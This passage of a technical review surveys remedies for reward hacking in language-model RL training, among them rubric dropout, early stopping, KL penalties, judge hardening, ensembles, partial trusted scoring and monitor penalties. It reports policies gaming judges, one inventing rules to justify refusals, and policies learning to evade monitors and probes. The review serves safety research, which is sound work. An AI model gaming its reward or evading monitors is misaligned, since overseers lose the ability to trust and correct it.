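These experiments suggest that a useful update needs trusted labels on answers like those the policy now writes. The labels can come from people, an answer key or a stronger judge, though with a stronger judge the policy will end up learning that judge's blind spots instead. More frequent updates are not necessarily better. Ackermann and colleagues got worse results when they retrained after every 25,000 or 50,000 samples than after every 100,000, probably because PPO's value model had to adapt each time. GRPO has no value model, so it may tolerate more frequent updates.

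### Rubric Dropout

A developer with a rubric can make the reward less predictable without changing the judge. At each training step, Yang and colleagues' method, Rubric Dropout, randomly removes about 30% or 50% of the criteria for a prompt, always keeps at least three, and calculates the score from the rest. The judge still marks every criterion in one call, so the method adds no judging compute.

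A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut every time. If the policy learns to satisfy "well organised" by opening with a list, it gets credit for that at every training step and on every prompt with a similar criterion. Dropout is meant to limit this by rewarding the shortcut only when the criterion happens to be in use.

All rollouts of a prompt must be graded on the same selection of criteria. Suppose two answers to the question about autumn leaves both cover the green and yellow pigments, which are worth 4 and 3 of the 10 points. If the first answer were graded without the green criterion, it would score 3/6, or 0.5. If the second were graded without the 2-point red criterion, it would score 7/8, or 0.88. GRPO would then push the policy towards the second answer and away from the first, even though they are equally good.

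Yang and colleagues also work out what dropout does to the learning signal. Let dₖ be the number of weighted points by which an answer beats its group's average on criterion k, and let f be the chance of dropping each criterion. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the answer's total lead has

mean = (1 − f) × Σ dₖ

variance = f(1 − f) × Σ dₖ²

Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. With f at 0.5, both have an average lead of 2, but the standard deviation of the lead is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. Dropout therefore gives a noisier signal to answers that depend on a single criterion, which should slow the learning of narrow shortcuts. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not as a proven explanation of their results.

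The table compares 8-billion-parameter policies trained with and without dropout, using the gold scores from the two-judge protocol.

| | No dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical: highest gold score | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| Medical: average gold score, steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Science: highest gold score | 67.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Science: average gold score, steps 400–600 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
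| Science: fall from the peak by step 600 | 21.5 | 18.0 | 16.4 |

Dropout improved science scores late in training by up to 7 points. It slowed the decline but did not stop it, and it made little difference to a policy's best score. The benefit lasted when the team extended the runs to two passes through the data. In science, the benefit was largest on criteria that require substance. With 50% dropout, the share of comparison criteria that the gold judge marked as met rose from 41.9% to 55.9%, while the share for criteria that require examples rose only from 59.5% to 63.4%.

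The medical gains are less certain. The team ran one medical setting twice, using a 4-billion-parameter policy with 50% dropout, and the late gold scores were 26.2 and 23.1. The policy without dropout scored 23.2, so dropout gained 3 points in one run and nothing in the other. A 2-point difference in a single pair of runs could therefore easily be chance, though the 7-point gain in science probably is not.

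Dropping too many criteria also causes problems. With 60% dropout, the medical policy scored slightly below the one without dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters. POW3R, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the rollouts, did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

Rubrics often contain redundant criteria, which weakens dropout. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together, which raises that figure to 50%. It improved on ordinary dropout in all six published comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain comes from the setting that the team ran twice, and averaging both runs of each method reduces it to about 0.9 points.

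Neither version helps with an error that affects the whole rubric. If a judge marks every criterion as met whenever an answer opens with a certain phrase, that answer gets full marks whichever criteria remain. Dropout also cannot add a penalty for false statements if the rubric lacks one.

### Early stopping and KL penalties

Stopping at the right time helped more than dropout in the same experiments. The science policy without dropout reached 67.5 near step 200, while the best dropout policy averaged 57.4 late in training. Even allowing for some luck in the highest of 30 measurements, stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a better policy with a third of the training.

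Early stopping needs a reliable signal, either from an independent check or from the run itself, and developers have to save checkpoints so they can return to an earlier version. Stopping early also cannot raise the policy's peak quality. If a judge's errors start to harm the policy almost at once, the best version may be the starting model. Dropout is a useful addition because it slows the decline, so stopping late does less harm.

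In one experiment, a KL penalty did little more than early stopping would have done, which was to keep the policy closer to its starting point. Gao and colleagues trained policies with penalties of different strengths and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. At any given KL divergence, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores but no better gold scores. They warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

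Newer experiments had similar results. A KL penalty did not stop the hacking in Liu and colleagues' experiments, and they left it out of their main runs because it brought no improvement. In Ackermann and colleagues' summarising experiments, both the strength of the penalty and its reference point affected the best gold score, so a badly chosen penalty can lower that score.

PPO and GRPO limit how far each update can move the policy from a recent version, rather than from the starting one. Gao and colleagues observed that this limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but could not explain why.

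### Hardening the judge on known failures

Developers can also look for answers that fool the judge, then change its instructions, rubric or training data to reject them. Reflection AI added graders for known faults between its attempts to train Beam, but it changed other things too, so the effect of the graders is unknown. Yang and colleagues describe a method called RIFL that extends every rubric with criteria that penalise known failures, but someone has to discover each failure and write the criterion for it.

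A general warning to the judge may not be enough. Liu and colleagues instructed their gold judge to watch for answers written to win high scores, but it still gave top scores to a policy that invented rules to justify its refusals.

More specific training can work, at least against a behaviour that developers have already seen. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) collected outputs from three programming runs in which the policy had learned to cheat. They trained a probe of the policy's activations to recognise the cheating, and penalised whatever it flagged. When they repeated the three runs with this penalty, there were no outbreaks of cheating. In seven runs with the training data in a different order, the probe still suppressed most of the cheating, but the policy's activations shifted in ways that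 made the probe less accurate. A hardened judge may therefore need more training after each run.

### Ensembles of reward models

Combining several judges was one of the main remedies researchers studied in 2024. The policy trains on the average of their scores or, more cautiously, on the lowest. If two judges give an answer 9 and a third gives it 3, the average is 7 and the lowest is 3. A trick then raises the reward much less unless it works on every judge.

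Coste and others reported in 2024 that ensembles helped against over-optimisation. Eisenstein and others concluded in the same year that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Taking the lowest score offers no protection when every judge overrates the same answer, and leading models often make the same mistakes. In an experiment by Sahoo and colleagues, the most cautious policy did the most damage when trained on the average of three reward models, which is weak evidence that starting from a more cautious policy does not solve this problem.

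Later work has looked for alternatives that need less compute. Another method from 2024 averages the weights of several reward models into a single judge, so only one model has to run during training, although developers still have to train them all. Yang and colleagues describe Rubric Dropout as an implicit ensemble, because each selection of criteria acts as a slightly different judge without requiring extra compute. However, these judges share one underlying model, so they have more errors in common than separate models would.

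### Occasional trusted scoring

A strong judge that is too expensive for every rollout could still score some of them. Suppose it scores a random share s of the groups and the cheap frozen judge scores the rest. If a trick has an average advantage of A under the cheap judge and −B under the trusted one, its overall advantage is

(1 − s) × A − s × B

This is negative only if s is greater than A / (A + B). When A and B are equal, the trusted judge has to score more than half of the groups. On a prompt that the policy cannot solve, the trusted judge gives every rollout the same low score, so B is zero and the trick is still rewarded in the groups that the cheap judge scores. The trusted scores have to discourage the trick on easier prompts instead.

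No experiment has directly tested using a gold judge for some groups and a cheap judge for the rest when both judges are language models. The closest evidence comes from arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, where a flaw that ruined the policy when it always worked did almost no harm when it worked only half the time. At the prices Yang and colleagues paid, using the gold judge for half of all groups would cost about ten times as much as using the cheap judge for everything, and using it for a fifth would cost nearly five times as much.

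Recalibrating a judge takes far fewer trusted labels. Agnihotri and Kapoor measured the average gap between their judge's confidence and its actual accuracy. When they calibrated the judge on mathematics, the gap on programming answers was 14 percentage points. Recalibrating it with 100 programming labels reduced the gap to 9 points. But this kind of adjustment raises or lowers scores without changing their order, so if the judge scored a wrong answer above a right one, it will still do so afterwards.

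An answer key can also limit what the judge decides. In their experiment on hard problems, Agnihotri and Kapoor gave right answers full marks and used the judge only to award wrong ones up to half a point for partial progress. The policy trained with this combined reward scored 75.7% on MATH-500, compared with 75.3% when trained with the answer key alone and 74.1% with the judge alone. These differences are too small to show which reward is best, but the combined reward ensured that no wrong answer could outscore a right one. Commit-first judging offers similar protection without an answer key, if the judge can solve the problem itself.

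### Penalising rollouts that a monitor flags

A monitor is a second model or a probe used to check rollouts for signs of reward hacking. Subtracting a penalty from the reward of flagged rollouts makes the monitor part of the reward, so the policy can learn to exploit the monitor too.

Wong and colleagues tested this with a 4-billion-parameter policy on programming, medical questions and short biographies, running each setting ten times. With simple penalties, most of the programming runs still ended in hacking. The policies learned to produce answers that the monitors failed to flag. Other language-model monitors, not used in training, also missed some of these answers, so replacing the monitor might not have exposed the problem.

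A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked. Simulated monitors that made random mistakes did at least as well as real ones with equal or better accuracy, because random mistakes, whether a monitor's or a judge's, give the policy no pattern to learn. Among language-model monitors that scored about the same before training, the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training.

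Penalising flagged rollouts weakly or rarely did not stop the hacking, while a strong penalty suppressed more of it but increased the policy's incentive to evade the monitor. Some policies under a strong penalty also stopped solving the task. With probes, discarding flagged rollouts instead of penalising them prevented the policy from shifting its activations to avoid detection, though the policy could still find hacks that the probe had never recognised.

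Easier problems reduced reward hacking even without a monitor. All the unmonitored policies learned to hack on the hardest set of programming problems, compared with 60% on the easiest set, presumably because honest attempts earned rewards more often. Wong and colleagues also combined easier problems with more sensitive and more capable monitors, which reduced flattery in the medical task to the level of a policy trained without the loophole. The same approach worked less well with a probe on biographies. They conclude that none of their methods fully removed reward hacking without some loss of performance.

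### The remedies compared

The experiments used different tasks and measures, so the sizes of the effects in this table are not directly comparable.

| Remedy | Error tested against | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating the judge with checked answers | Natural errors of a 1.5B mathematics judge | Average accuracy of 58.0%, against 29.2% with the judge frozen and 57.5% with a rule-based checker | Reference answers and judge training at every step |
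| Reweighting old labels | Drift away from the judge's training data | Win rate up from 62.9% to 73.6%, partly from a changed KL penalty | Periodic retraining of the judge, no new labels |
| Updating the judge from its own scores | General judging errors | Judge's accuracy up by 1.3 points with the best method, down by about 7 with the worst | Judge training at every step, no new labels |
| Calibrating a frozen judge | Misplaced confidence and a preference for one option's position | No growing gap in 100 steps, but a less well calibrated judge also held up | About 1,000 labels and a large judge |
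| Rubric Dropout | Undeserved credit from gpt-4o-mini | Late gold score up by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science | No extra judging |
| Early stopping | The same errors | Would have kept peaks 3 and 17 points above the late averages without dropout | An independent check and saved checkpoints |
| KL penalty | Natural errors of learned judges | No better trade-off in one study, and no prevention of hacking in another | Slower change, with a setting to tune |
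| Hardening on known failures | Behaviour seen in earlier runs | Worked for some known behaviour, missed a new deception | Finding each failure and revising the judge |
| Ensembles | Errors that differ between judges | Reduced hacking but did not eliminate it | Several judges to train, and usually to run |
| Trusted scores for some groups | A planted flaw that worked only part of the time | No exploitation when the flaw worked half of the time | About ten times the scoring cost, if a strong judge scores half of the groups |
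| Penalties from a monitor | Loopholes in three training tasks | From no benefit to near-complete suppression, depending on the design | Running the monitor, and a risk that the policy learns to evade it |
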